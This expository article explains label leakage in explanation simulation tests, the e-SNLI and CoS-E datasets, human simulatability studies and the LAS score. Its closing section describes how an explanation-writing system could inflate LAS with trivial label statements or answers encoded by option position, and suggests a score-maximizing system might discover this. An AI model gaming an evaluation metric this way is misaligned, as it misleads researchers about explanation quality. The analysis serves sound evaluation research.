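# Label leakage in explanation simulation tests and leakage-adjusted simulatability

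## How explanations can give away the answer in a simulation test

A simulation test judges an explanation of a machine-learning model by how much it helps an observer, called the simulator, predict the model's outputs. The simulator can be a person or a second model, and the model it predicts is called the task model. Label leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the output that the simulator has to predict, so the simulator scores well without learning anything about how the task model decides. To correct for this, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. LAS gives equal weight to the group of explanations that leak and the group that do not. Leakage is still a problem in these tests. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that, once they had hidden the class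 names, an explanation that only names the predicted class beat every method they compared it with.

### The forward simulation test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it", and they suggested experiments instead. In one, called forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, called counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must work out what change would alter it.

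Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. They value this property because it indicates that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. In the forward test as first proposed, however, the person sees an explanation for the same input they are asked about, and the proposal does not restrict what the explanation may contain.

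The usual score is simulation accuracy, the share of items on which the simulator's prediction matches the task model's output. With N items, inputs x, explanations e and task-model outputs ŷ, it is

Acc = (1/N) · Σ 1[simulator's prediction from xᵢ and eᵢ equals ŷᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Now let the explanation be "the answer is B" whenever the task model outputs B. Any simulator that can read scores 100%. Two obvious repairs fail. An experimenter can subtract the input-only baseline, meaning the accuracy that the simulator reaches from the input without an explanation. If that baseline is 70%, the trivial explanation gains 30 points, which is the most that any explanation could gain. Or the experimenter can add items that the task model gets wrong, but "the answer is B" reports wrong outputs as reliably as right ones.

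*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites a document classifier that distinguished texts on Christianity from texts on atheism with 94% accuracy, but relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". If each explanation simply named the label, as in "the classifier chose atheism", an observer could predict every output and get a perfect score without suspecting that the classifier relied on the headers.

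An honest explainer can also give away the answer. Hase and Bansal cite LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around a single input. Its explanations include a predicted probability for the output, which nearly reveals the answer. They conclude that the original forward test is trivial for many explanation methods.

This weakness matters most when people use explanations to predict what a model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) addresses simulatability for language models that explain themselves, with safety audits as one use. Its example is a model that reports refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the report is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict which harmless prompts the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer. The explanation "I refused this prompt" would be just as accurate, but it covers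 only one case, which the auditor has already seen.

### Which label, and which leakage

Simulation tests concern the predicted label, which is the task model's own output, right or wrong. The gold label is the correct answer recorded in the dataset. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain why simulation uses the predicted label in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, or how convincing people find it. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not use gold labels, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and because gold labels bring in human expectations of what the model ought to do.

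Researchers do not always use the model's output as the target. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) scores rationales by how much they help a predictor reach the gold label, because the models it studied often degenerated under added noise and their outputs could no longer be simulated. *REV* (2022) lists this choice of target as the main difference between that score and LAS. When a task model is accurate, its outputs mostly match the gold labels, so a simulator that simply solves the task will seem to understand the model. The input-only baseline is meant to detect this.

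Jacovi and Goldberg also include forward simulation among the checks on faithfulness. One common assumption is that an explanation is unfaithful if following it leads to different decisions from the model's. This check can show that an explanation is unfaithful but can't confirm that it is faithful, because a trivial explanation always leads to the model's decision and so passes.

Label leakage also differs from data leakage, a fault in how researchers build and test predictive models. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from data collection, sampling or preparation. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) describes one variety, in which a feature is practically a synonym of the target. In both kinds of leakage, the predictor's inputs contain the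 answer. But data leakage inflates the measured accuracy of a model, while label leakage inflates the measured quality of an explanation. Researchers can delete a feature that nearly duplicates the target, but they can't delete the explanation, because it is what they are testing.

### Free-text rationales and two datasets

Leakage is hardest to control in free-text rationales, which are explanations written in ordinary sentences. Much of the work on these rationales uses two collections of human explanations.

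The first, e-SNLI, extends a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Camburu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to explain the gold labels. In one item, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the worker explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues had asked for self-contained explanations that would make sense to someone who hadn't read the two sentences. This request is sensible for making a readable dataset, but it also encourages explanations from which a reader can recover the label without the sentences.

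The second collection is Common Sense Explanations, or CoS-E, by Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Its questions are multiple-choice, with three options each in the first version. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The worker, who knew the gold answer, wrote that a hamburger with friends usually "indicates a good time". A reader can choose "have fun" from that explanation without seeing the question.

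### Three forms of leakage

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, describe label leakage as a rationale restating or paraphrasing the label, which opens a shortcut for whoever has to infer it. In datasets with a fixed set of labels, the shape of a sentence can do the same work. The item with the stick can illustrate all three forms, with explanations made up for the purpose:

| Form of leakage | Explanation | What reveals the label |
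|---|---|---|
| Stating the label | "The answer is contradiction." | The label's name |
| Paraphrasing it | "If the first sentence is true, the second must be false." | The definition of a contradiction |
| A typical sentence pattern | "One cannot hold a stick and be empty-handed simultaneously." | The frame "one cannot … and … simultaneously" |

The first two sentences would fit any contradiction in the dataset. They are trivial explanations. The third identifies the actual conflict between holding a stick and having empty hands, yet its frame alone would be enough for a simulator that had seen other items. (Explanations that consist only of highlighted input words can leak too, by carrying the label in a code.)

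Such sentence patterns are common throughout e-SNLI. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) note that annotators often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and the "one cannot" frame for contradictions. They attribute these patterns to the nature of the task, since nobody had told the annotators to use them. e-SNLI's creators had searched the data for explanations that only inserted the full premise and hypothesis into a stock frame, and had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that matched, but the frames remained in other explanations.

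An experiment in *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) shows how much a model can infer from an explanation's frame. The system generates three explanations for every sentence pair, one arguing for each label. A classifier then reads the pair and the explanations and picks a label. A generated explanation can be absurd and still reveal which label it supports. For a premise about two women embracing, the explanation for contradiction is "The women cannot be embracing if they are hugging goodbye."

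Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one that argued for the same label but came from a different item. In one version of the system, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. The classifier evidently relied on which label each explanation argued for, and little on what the explanation was about. When Kumar and Talukdar trained the classifier to score mismatched explanations lower, the same swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance for three labels.

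In 2018, Camburu and colleagues measured how far the explanation alone determines the label across e-SNLI. They trained a network on the explanations without the two sentences, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test items. They welcomed this result because they wanted to build a system that writes an explanation first and then derives the label from it. In a simulation test, however, the same result means that the simulator hardly needs the input.

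They also pointed out that explanations need not give away the label. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". A simulator cannot infer the label from that explanation alone, but the explanation supplies the fact needed to work out the answer from the input.

### Why earlier evaluations missed the problem

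Before 2020, researchers mostly scored generated explanations by how closely they resembled human ones. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) describes the usual practice for sentence-pair tasks as label accuracy plus BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the word sequences a text shares with reference texts. BLEU does not take the task model's decision into account. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the gold label is A but the model outputs B. The human reference explanation supports A, so the model's explanation earns a higher BLEU score if it also supports A, even though this contradicts the model's own output.

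BLEU did badly even as a measure of how closely explanations resemble human ones. In the e-SNLI paper, one model's explanations scored 22.40, nearly the same as the 22.51 that human annotators reached when scored against one another. Yet when Camburu and colleagues checked the first hundred test items by hand, only about 35% of the explanations that accompanied correct labels were correct. On CoS-E, Rajani and colleagues recorded a peak BLEU score of only 4.1 for explanations that still raised accuracy on the task. *e-ViL* (2021), which used human scores for 3,566 explanations of answers about images, reports no statistically significant correlation between BLEU and human judgment on one of its datasets. The best automatic measures reached a correlation of only 0.293.

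Human ratings do not fix leakage, because they measure how plausible an explanation seems. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Leakage may even raise an explanation's ratings. When Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a high rating was whether a simulator could get the label from the explanation alone.

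The "explanation accuracy" that Kumar and Talukdar reported for NILE falls short in a related way. Hase and colleagues describe it as a test of whether people can recover the gold label from the explanation, so "the answer is entailment" would pass whenever entailment is correct. Kumar and Talukdar describe it somewhat differently, with five annotators giving yes-or-no verdicts on whether each explanation was correct for 100 test items. On either account, explanations are judged against the gold label, and nobody tries to predict the task model's output.

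In their results, one version of NILE had on average 82.4 correct explanations out of 100. A comparison system, which chose its label from the two sentences and only then attached the ready-made explanation for that label, had 81.4. The scores were only one point apart, even though the comparison system's explanations could not have influenced its choices. Kumar and Talukdar recognized this problem and argued for testing faithfulness separately, which is why they ran the swapping experiment.

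### Good explanations leak as well

The simplest fix, discarding every explanation that leaks, would remove most of the data. To estimate how many leak, Hase and colleagues trained T5, a general-purpose language model, as a simulator and counted an explanation as leaking if T5 could predict the label from the explanation alone. By this count, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak, which would leave roughly 140 of the 950 CoS-E development items and 300 of the nearly 10,000 e-SNLI test items.

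These rates count lucky guesses as leaks. With three possible answers, a simulator that guesses at random is right a third of the time. If T5 guessed at random wherever an explanation gave no clue to the answer, the true share for CoS-E would be nearer 78%. The rate also depends on the reader. Rajani and colleagues found that BERT, an earlier language model, picked the right CoS-E answer 84.5% of the time from the explanation and the options without the question, against 63.8% from the question and the options without an explanation. Crowdworkers who saw only the explanation and the options were right 52% of the time. BERT had trained on thousands of such explanations and could use patterns that a person seeing one for the first time would miss.

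Leakage is also defined in different ways, which affects what a remedy should target. Jiang and colleagues define it as restatement and paraphrase, the part of a rationale that adds nothing. The T5 count more broadly includes any explanation whose content points to one answer. In CoS-E, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer word for word, well short of 85%. Some of the rest are paraphrases, like the hamburger's "good time", and others are ordinary reasons. For example, one question asks why people could not understand a drunk man, and the explanation is that drunk people "have difficulty speaking". With the options "lower standards", "slurred speech" and "falling down", this leaves little doubt about the answer, even though it is also the right explanation to give.

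Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a defect in an explanation. Non-leaking explanations are no better as a group, and some are wrong. Their example is a CoS-E question about when people buy more products, where the answer is "economic boom" and the full human explanation is "being able to use". That phrase is one of the incorrect options, so it points the simulator to the wrong answer and counts as non-leaking. A test that kept only non-leaking explanations would keep this one.

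## A 2020 human study that separated explained examples from test items

An experimenter can stop leaky explanations from giving away the test answers by explaining one set of items and testing the simulator on another. Hase and Bansal did this in a 2020 study with human simulators.

### Earlier tests on explained items

The 2020 study criticized three earlier studies for asking people to predict a model's output on the same items that the explanations were about. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed crowdworkers movie reviews with some words highlighted and asked them to guess a classifier's output. They were right 52% of the time when the highlights were random, and 85% of the time when LIME, at its most thorough setting, had picked the words that counted most towards the output.

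One of the reviews has a negative gold label, but the classifier called it positive, and the highlights include "funniest" and "hilarious". A worker who notices only those two words will guess "positive". The highlights may also teach the worker that cheerful words sway the classifier even in a hostile review. Nobody can tell from the 85% how much of the gain came from each effect.

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, showed workers only five key words from each review and asked whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. The workers' answers matched the classifier's output 44.7% of the time when the key words came from the researchers' own method. With LIME's key words, they matched 33.8% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among three options. The study used only reviews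 that the classifier had got right, so workers who correctly judged a review's sentiment always matched the classifier's output.

The complaint fits the third study less well. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues had people predict how a model would answer questions about images. In most conditions, people saw explanations, such as heatmaps of the image regions the model relied on, next to the test items. But one condition showed explanations only during training, and other participants trained without any. None of the explanations produced a statistically significant gain. Hase and Bansal say that no earlier evaluation had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained, but that seems too strong given these training conditions.

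A screenshot of Hase and Bansal's test materials shows how LIME's predicted probability reveals the classifier's output. The review calls a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", and LIME lists five words with weights that sum to −0.13. Adding this to the baseline of 0.54 gives the last line, "Total evidence: 0.41". The total estimates the classifier's probability for "positive", so a figure below 0.5 points to "negative". The classifier did output "negative", although the gold label was positive. If a forward test displayed this explanation next to the item, a participant could predict the output from the last line and ignore the five words.

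### The forward test, phase by phase

Hase and Bansal used two datasets. One consists of sentences from movie reviews, which a neural network classifies as positive or negative. The other is tabular, with facts about individuals from which a second network predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Each participant worked with one explanation method and went through four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with its gold label and the model's output but no explanation.
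2. The participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on the time available.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again.

Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting. The score for an explanation method is accuracy in phase 4 minus accuracy in phase 2.

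An explanation that only restates the model's output should not improve participants' accuracy in this design. "The model answered positive", attached to one of the 16 examples, repeats an output that the participant saw in phase 1 and has no bearing on the new inputs. Hase and Bansal did not test such an explanation, but this expectation follows from the design.

### The counterfactual test

The explanation is for an original input, and the participant predicts the model's output for an edited copy. Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted people to think up a change that would alter the output. Hase and Bansal supplied the changes instead, because this was easier at scale. An algorithm either replaced words with similar ones, usually no more than five, or changed one to three facts about a person.

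Participants saw the original input, its gold label, the model's output and an edited copy of the input. They first predicted the model's output on each edited copy without explanations, then predicted again on the same copies with an explanation of each original output. About half of the edits changed the output, so a participant who always predicted no change would score about 50%. A trivial explanation is again useless because it repeats the original output, which participants could already see.

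An accurate explanation can be useless too. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the edited copy "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the output changed to negative. One of the methods, Anchor, looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same output, and here it returned the single word "bittersweet". That rule does not cover a sentence from which the word has gone. After seeing explanations from the various methods, participants answered this item correctly 7 times out of 13. (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows the same setup with language models that explain their own answers.)

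### What the four design choices block

Hase and Bansal describe their tests as the first to combine four precautions. One is to separate the explained items from the test items. This blocks direct leakage, because a trivial explanation that only states the model's output for one item doesn't reveal its output for another.

The unexplained baseline removes what people learn just from watching the model, which can be a lot. Chandrasekaran and colleagues told some participants the image model's actual answer after each of 50 practice guesses. These participants then predicted its exact answers 51% of the time, against 21% for those who had no such feedback. Neither group had seen an explanation. Without a baseline, an experimenter who added explanations to the practice round would have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

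Balancing the items by model correctness stops participants from succeeding by doing the task themselves. The movie classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who judged every review in a random sample correctly would also predict about 81% of the classifier's outputs. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which lowers that participant's score to 50%.

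People do fall back on their own judgment. When Nguyen highlighted ten random words, workers correctly predicted the classifier's output for 65% of the positive reviews it got right, but for only 36% of the positive reviews it called negative. Nguyen had also sampled both right and wrong outputs, so this precaution was not entirely new. Its drawback is that the model errs far more often in a balanced test than it does in use.

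Forced answers matter most for methods like Anchor, whose rules may be very reliable but apply to few inputs. In an earlier test of Anchor, people could answer "I don't know", and the researchers measured accuracy only on the items people answered. Under that scheme, someone who answers 5 of 20 two-option items and gets all 5 right has an accuracy of 100%. If they must also guess at the other 15, their accuracy falls to about 62.5%, which better reflects how much of the model's behavior they can predict.

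### Two clear gains

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and tested ten a second time with a new dataset and method, for a total of 39 tests. The tests produced 1,103 forward responses and 1,063 counterfactual responses. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs on movie reviews and 70.7% on the tabular data.

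Of the five explanation methods, only LIME and Prototype produced statistically clear gains in the main results. LIME raised accuracy on the tabular data by 11.25 percentage points (p = .014). Prototype, which classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = .032). Prototype is itself a classifier, so students in that condition were predicting the behavior of a different task model than the other students were.

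Neither gain comes from the forward test alone. LIME's figure combines forward and counterfactual responses. Its forward gain across both datasets was 5.70 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .197). The main results contain twenty comparisons, five methods in each of four groupings of the data. Even if no explanation had any effect, we would expect about one of the twenty to pass the 5% threshold.

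In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue that the gold labels in tests of this design serve no purpose in training and can bias participants. They also point out that practice can be mistaken for an effect of the explanations when the same people always see the items first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal had no group that reread the 16 examples without explanations, so they could not measure the effect of practice. Practice probably doesn't account for all of LIME's gain, since students given Prototype explanations had the same practice on the tabular data and improved by only 1.68 points. It would also tend to inflate gains, so it cannot explain why most methods showed none.

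The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted correct answers. On the tabular data, a composite of the other four methods received the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but raised accuracy by only 0.33 points.

### Why a null result need not mean an uninformative explanation

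Much of the uncertainty comes from the study's small size. It covered ten combinations of dataset and method, with about four tests for each. The composite explanations gained 3.80 points on movie reviews, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +15, so a substantial benefit remains possible. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

Separating the explained examples from the test items also creates a difficulty that a larger sample would not remove. Participants must find a general pattern in 16 explained cases, remember it and apply it to new ones, whereas with an explanation beside the test item they would only have to read it. LIME showed five words per review, so 16 explanations cover at most 80 words, and a new review may contain none of them. Some ways of choosing examples cover more of a model's behavior, but Hase and Bansal left them out because these did not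 suit every explanation method. They suggest that LIME and Anchor might have done better in the forward test with examples chosen this way.

Some students reported that they found it hard to retain what they had learned. Prototype's results fit this account. It gained 9.53 points in the counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed on the screen, and lost 2.64 in the forward test, where it did not. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people see them side by side with the inputs. (A model used as a simulator can train on thousands of explained examples, which is not practical for people.)

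Explanations shown only in training can help people predict a classifier's outputs on new items if the pattern is simple enough. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online, assigned different people to each condition and showed explanations only in training. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background of the picture. In the last of three sessions, participants who had trained with the best heatmap method correctly predicted 84.1% of its outputs, against 62.9% for those who had trained without explanations. The heatmaps showed the rule, which is easy to apply to a new picture. Another classifier labelled everyday photographs, and half of the images used were ones it had got wrong. For that classifier, none of the six methods improved on training without explanations overall.

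*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that a null result can hide useful information. Participants predicted whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. To make remembering easier, the researchers gave one test review after every two training reviews, and they hid the explanations during the test. One classifier was a linear model whose explanations highlighted words according to the weights it actually used. Even so, simulation accuracy was 54.5% with explanations and 53.1% without, a difference well within chance.

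Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit each review to lower the classifier's confidence in its output. For a classifier built on BERT, the most effective explanation combined highlights with a list of 40 telltale words, both from a linear model that imitated the classifier. In the test phase, participants who had trained with this explanation cut the classifier's confidence by 23.6 points on average, against 9.2 for those who had trained without one. But they predicted its outputs no more accurately (55.7% against 57.1%), so a forward simulation test alone would not have shown the explanation's benefit. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and outputs without understanding how all the words in a review combine.

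People can struggle to predict a model's outputs even when they don't have to remember its explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people on artificial data with a simulated classifier. They set the classifier's decision rule themselves, which let them control exactly how much of each explanation was correct. Participants saw a line graph with a highlighted region and predicted which of two classes the classifier would choose. The highlighting stayed in view during the test. Participants were less accurate when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, but even with fully correct highlighting, only some predicted well above chance. High scores were not conclusive evidence of understanding, because some people who predicted the outputs accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier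 had used.

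## How the leakage-adjusted simulatability score is calculated

Hase and Bansal did not show explanations with the test items, which made their test hard for participants who had only 16 explained examples to learn from. Later in 2020, Hase and colleagues went back to showing the explanation with the test item and corrected for leakage in the scoring instead. Their simulator is normally T5, the language model they also used to count leaking explanations.

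### The causal argument

Hase and colleagues start from a causal diagram with three influences on whether a simulator's prediction is correct: the input, the explanation's semantic content, and whether the explanation leaks the output. They use "semantic content" to mean information that helps the simulator work out the output in the context of the input. They want to credit the explanation only for its semantic content, so they try to remove the other two influences.

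To remove the influence of the input, they subtract the input-only baseline item by item. For item i, with input xᵢ, explanation eᵢ and task-model output ŷᵢ, the effect of the explanation is

dᵢ = 1[prediction from xᵢ and eᵢ equals ŷᵢ] − 1[prediction from xᵢ alone equals ŷᵢ].

The effect is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and 0 if it changes nothing.

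For the leak, they borrow a standard method from causal inference. A researcher who suspects that age distorts a drug trial can measure the drug's effect separately in younger and older patients. Hase and colleagues likewise measure the effect of explanations separately among those that leak and those that don't. They cannot observe leakage directly, so they use a proxy. The simulator sees the explanation without the input, and the leakage indicator records whether it still predicts the output:

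kᵢ = 1[prediction from eᵢ alone equals ŷᵢ].

### The formula

Let n₁ be the number of explanations with k = 1 (leaking) and n₀ the number with k = 0 (non-leaking). The score is the plain average of the mean effects in the two groups:

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) · Σ dᵢ, summed over the items with kᵢ = 1

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) · Σ dᵢ, summed over the items with kᵢ = 0

LAS = ½ · (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100 and report it in percentage points. An ordinary average over all N items would instead weight each group by its size:

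raw gain = (n₁/N) · LAS₁ + (n₀/N) · LAS₀.

Hase and colleagues weighted the two groups equally "to avoid favoring the larger subset". By their count, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so the raw gain there would come almost entirely from LAS₁. LAS can also be read as the gain a set of explanations would show if exactly half of them leaked and the effect within each group stayed the same.

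The score in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* is a raw gain of this kind. It is computed on gold labels and, as *REV* points out, does not adjust for leakage. More recently, *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) applied the LAS formula to the reasoning that language models write when prompted.

### Training one simulator to make three predictions

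The formula uses predictions made from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues train a single T5 model with 220 million parameters to predict the task model's outputs in all three cases. In each training batch, they delete the whole input from some randomly chosen items and the whole explanation from others, so the simulator learns to predict when either is missing. At test time, they delete whichever part the prediction should not use.

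Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and, given only the input, did worse than a model trained on inputs alone. A weak baseline makes explanations look better than they are. If a properly trained simulator would reach 70% accuracy from the input alone but one trained without this step reaches only 60%, every explanation method's score is ten points too high, provided the shortfall is the same in both leakage groups.

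Hase and colleagues tuned how much each kind of prediction counted in the simulator's training. For e-SNLI, the weights were 0.4 for input and explanation together, 0.4 for the input alone and 0.2 for the explanation alone. For CoS-E, they were 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The CoS-E simulator was therefore never trained to predict from an explanation alone, although the leakage indicator depends on that prediction. This simulator may miss some leaks that one with that training would detect.

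An alternative is to train separate simulators, one that reads only inputs and another that reads inputs with explanations. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) did this in *FRAME*, as *Measuring Association* had done. They explain that the task model can't serve as its own simulator because it would predict its own outputs perfectly from the input, leaving no room for an explanation to help. When they tried this anyway on CoS-E and added the bare predicted label to the question, accuracy fell by 34 points, presumably because the model had never learned how to use a label in its input.

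The baseline also varies between items, because a simulator that can do the task tends to predict the correct answer. Chan and colleagues found that on e-SNLI, the bare predicted label helped a pretrained simulator about 33 points more on items the task model got wrong than on items it got right. This is probably because the simulator rarely predicts a mistake from the input alone. Two task models with different error rates can therefore get different scores for equally trivial explanations.

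### A worked example

Suppose a system has written 1,000 explanations and the simulator can recover the output from 900 of them without the input. The simulator's results, invented for illustration, are as follows:

| | Leaking | Non-leaking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct from the input alone | 630 (70%) | 60 (60%) | 690 (69%) |
| Correct from the input and explanation | 882 (98%) | 48 (48%) | 930 (93%) |
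| Effect of the explanations, in points | +28 | −12 | +24 |

LAS is ½ · (28 − 12) = 8 points. This is lower than the raw gain over the baseline, which is 24 points, because LAS gives the poor results in the small group as much weight as the good results in the large one. Judged by the raw gain or by simulation accuracy, which is 93%, the explanations would seem very good.

If a second system leaks in only 500 of its 1,000 explanations, with the same effects of +28 and −12 within the groups, its raw gain is 8 points, a third of the first system's, but it has the same LAS of 8. The strongest argument for the score is that a system can't raise it just by leaking more often if the effects within each group stay the same.

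The drawback is that a few items strongly affect the score. In the first system's results, one more correct prediction adds half a point to LAS in the small non-leaking group, but about 0.06 in the large leaking group. Losing 12 correct predictions in the non-leaking group therefore lowers LAS by 6 points, while gaining 252 in the leaking group raises it by only 14.

### Two items from CoS-E

Hase and colleagues also report scores for single items, which are the values of d. One item is a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A T5-based system explained its answer with "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." The simulator could pick "exhaustion" from the explanation alone, so k = 1. It was wrong when given only the question but right when also given the explanation,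 so d = 1 and the item raises LAS₁.

The "economic boom" question has the opposite outcome. Its explanation came from a human annotator, so ŷ is the annotator's answer. The simulator predicted that answer correctly from the question but switched to a wrong one after reading the explanation "being able to use," so d = −1. The item is non-leaking (k = 0), and if that group had 100 items, this one alone would lower LAS by half a point.

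The marathon explanation repeats the answer in a slightly different form and adds only that running too hard causes it, which was already more or less stated in the question. "The answer is exhaustion" would have earned the same scores, k = 1 and d = 1.

### What the leakage indicator counts as a leak

Some useless explanations end up in the leaking group because of lucky guesses. With three options, this happens to about a third of them. If none of the explanations has any effect, the score barely changes, since both groups average about zero. In a mixed set, however, the lucky guesses distort the score. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 explanations reveal the output and raise accuracy by 28 points, while the other 300 are useless. A perfect indicator would give LAS₁ = 28, LAS₀ = 0 and a score of 14. With lucky guesses, about 100 useless explanations move into the leaking group, which lowers LAS₁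 to 24.5 and the score to about 12.

The simulator's guesses may also be unevenly spread across labels. A simulator that answers "contradiction" whenever an e-SNLI explanation is uninformative would mark such explanations as leaking exactly when the task model had output "contradiction".

A more serious problem is that good reasons also leak the label. In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a girl running in a wool hat and the hypothesis is "A boy runs into a wall." The explanation, "A girl is not a boy", identifies the conflict between the sentences, but a reader who sees only that line will guess "contradiction". In another item, a man of the cloth puts a black substance on a man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The human explanation, "You can not infer they are at church", nearly restates the definition of the neutral label. The leakage indicator is 1 for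 both, yet the second explanation, which mostly states the label, scored 1, while the first, which gives a reason, scored 0.

The causal diagram separates an explanation's content from label leakage, but k depends on both. Grouping explanations by k therefore also groups them partly by how informative they are.

The leakage indicator also depends on the simulator. One question asks where there is likely to be more than just a kosher restaurant, and the answer is New York City. The human explanation, "kosher restaurant is not in new york city", counted as leaking for T5 but not for the human simulator. T5 may have picked New York City only because the explanation mentions it.

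The non-leaking group also mixes explanations that reveal nothing with explanations that point clearly to a wrong answer, like "being able to use". Even an explanation that states the wrong label outright would count as non-leaking. The useful explanations in this group help only in combination with the input. An example from the e-SNLI paper is "A woman is a person", which fits both an entailment and a contradiction. If a system produces few useful explanations and some misleading ones, LAS₀ will be negative.

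### What equal weighting controls for

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, object that averaging the two groups does not obviously solve the problem, especially when the leaking explanations are trivial. The definition of LAS₁ supports their objection. Within the leaking group, the score compares the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation. Removing the explanation also removes the leak, so the score measures the combined effect of content and leak, and explanations that only state the label get full credit. Separating the two effects would require holding the leak fixed while varying the content, for example by comparing each explanation with a bare statement of the same label. Accuracy would be a poor measure for that comparison, because the bare statement already brings the simulator close to 100%.

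Equal weighting does limit how much the leaking group can contribute, to half of LAS₁. But the system that writes the explanations also determines which group each one falls into, and it can exploit this. In the worked example, 60 predictions in the non-leaking group were right from the input and 48 were right with the explanation. Suppose that the explanations spoiled 20 right predictions and repaired 8 wrong ones. The system now replaces the 20 harmful explanations with "the answer is B", or whichever label applies. They move to the leaking group, where the simulator was right before and is right again, so each has an effect of zero. LAS₁ slips from 28 to 27.4. LAS₀ rises from −12 to +10, because 80 items remain and the explanations improve 8 of them. The score goes from 8 to 18.7, although the system has only swapped bad explanations for empty ones. (Replacing a misleading explanation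 is arguably an improvement, but hardly one that should more than double the score.)

A trivial explanation can also go undetected by the leakage indicator, k. On a multiple-choice question, it could read "the answer is the option listed second". If the experimenter hides the options along with the question, this explanation gives no clue to the answer, and k will be 1 only by luck. But a trained simulator that sees the question and options can find the answer every time. At a baseline of 70%, both groups would then gain 30 points and LAS would be 30, the highest score possible. Hase and colleagues did not test an explanation of this kind. Ordinary explanations are unlikely to take this form by accident, but a system trained to maximize the score might find it.

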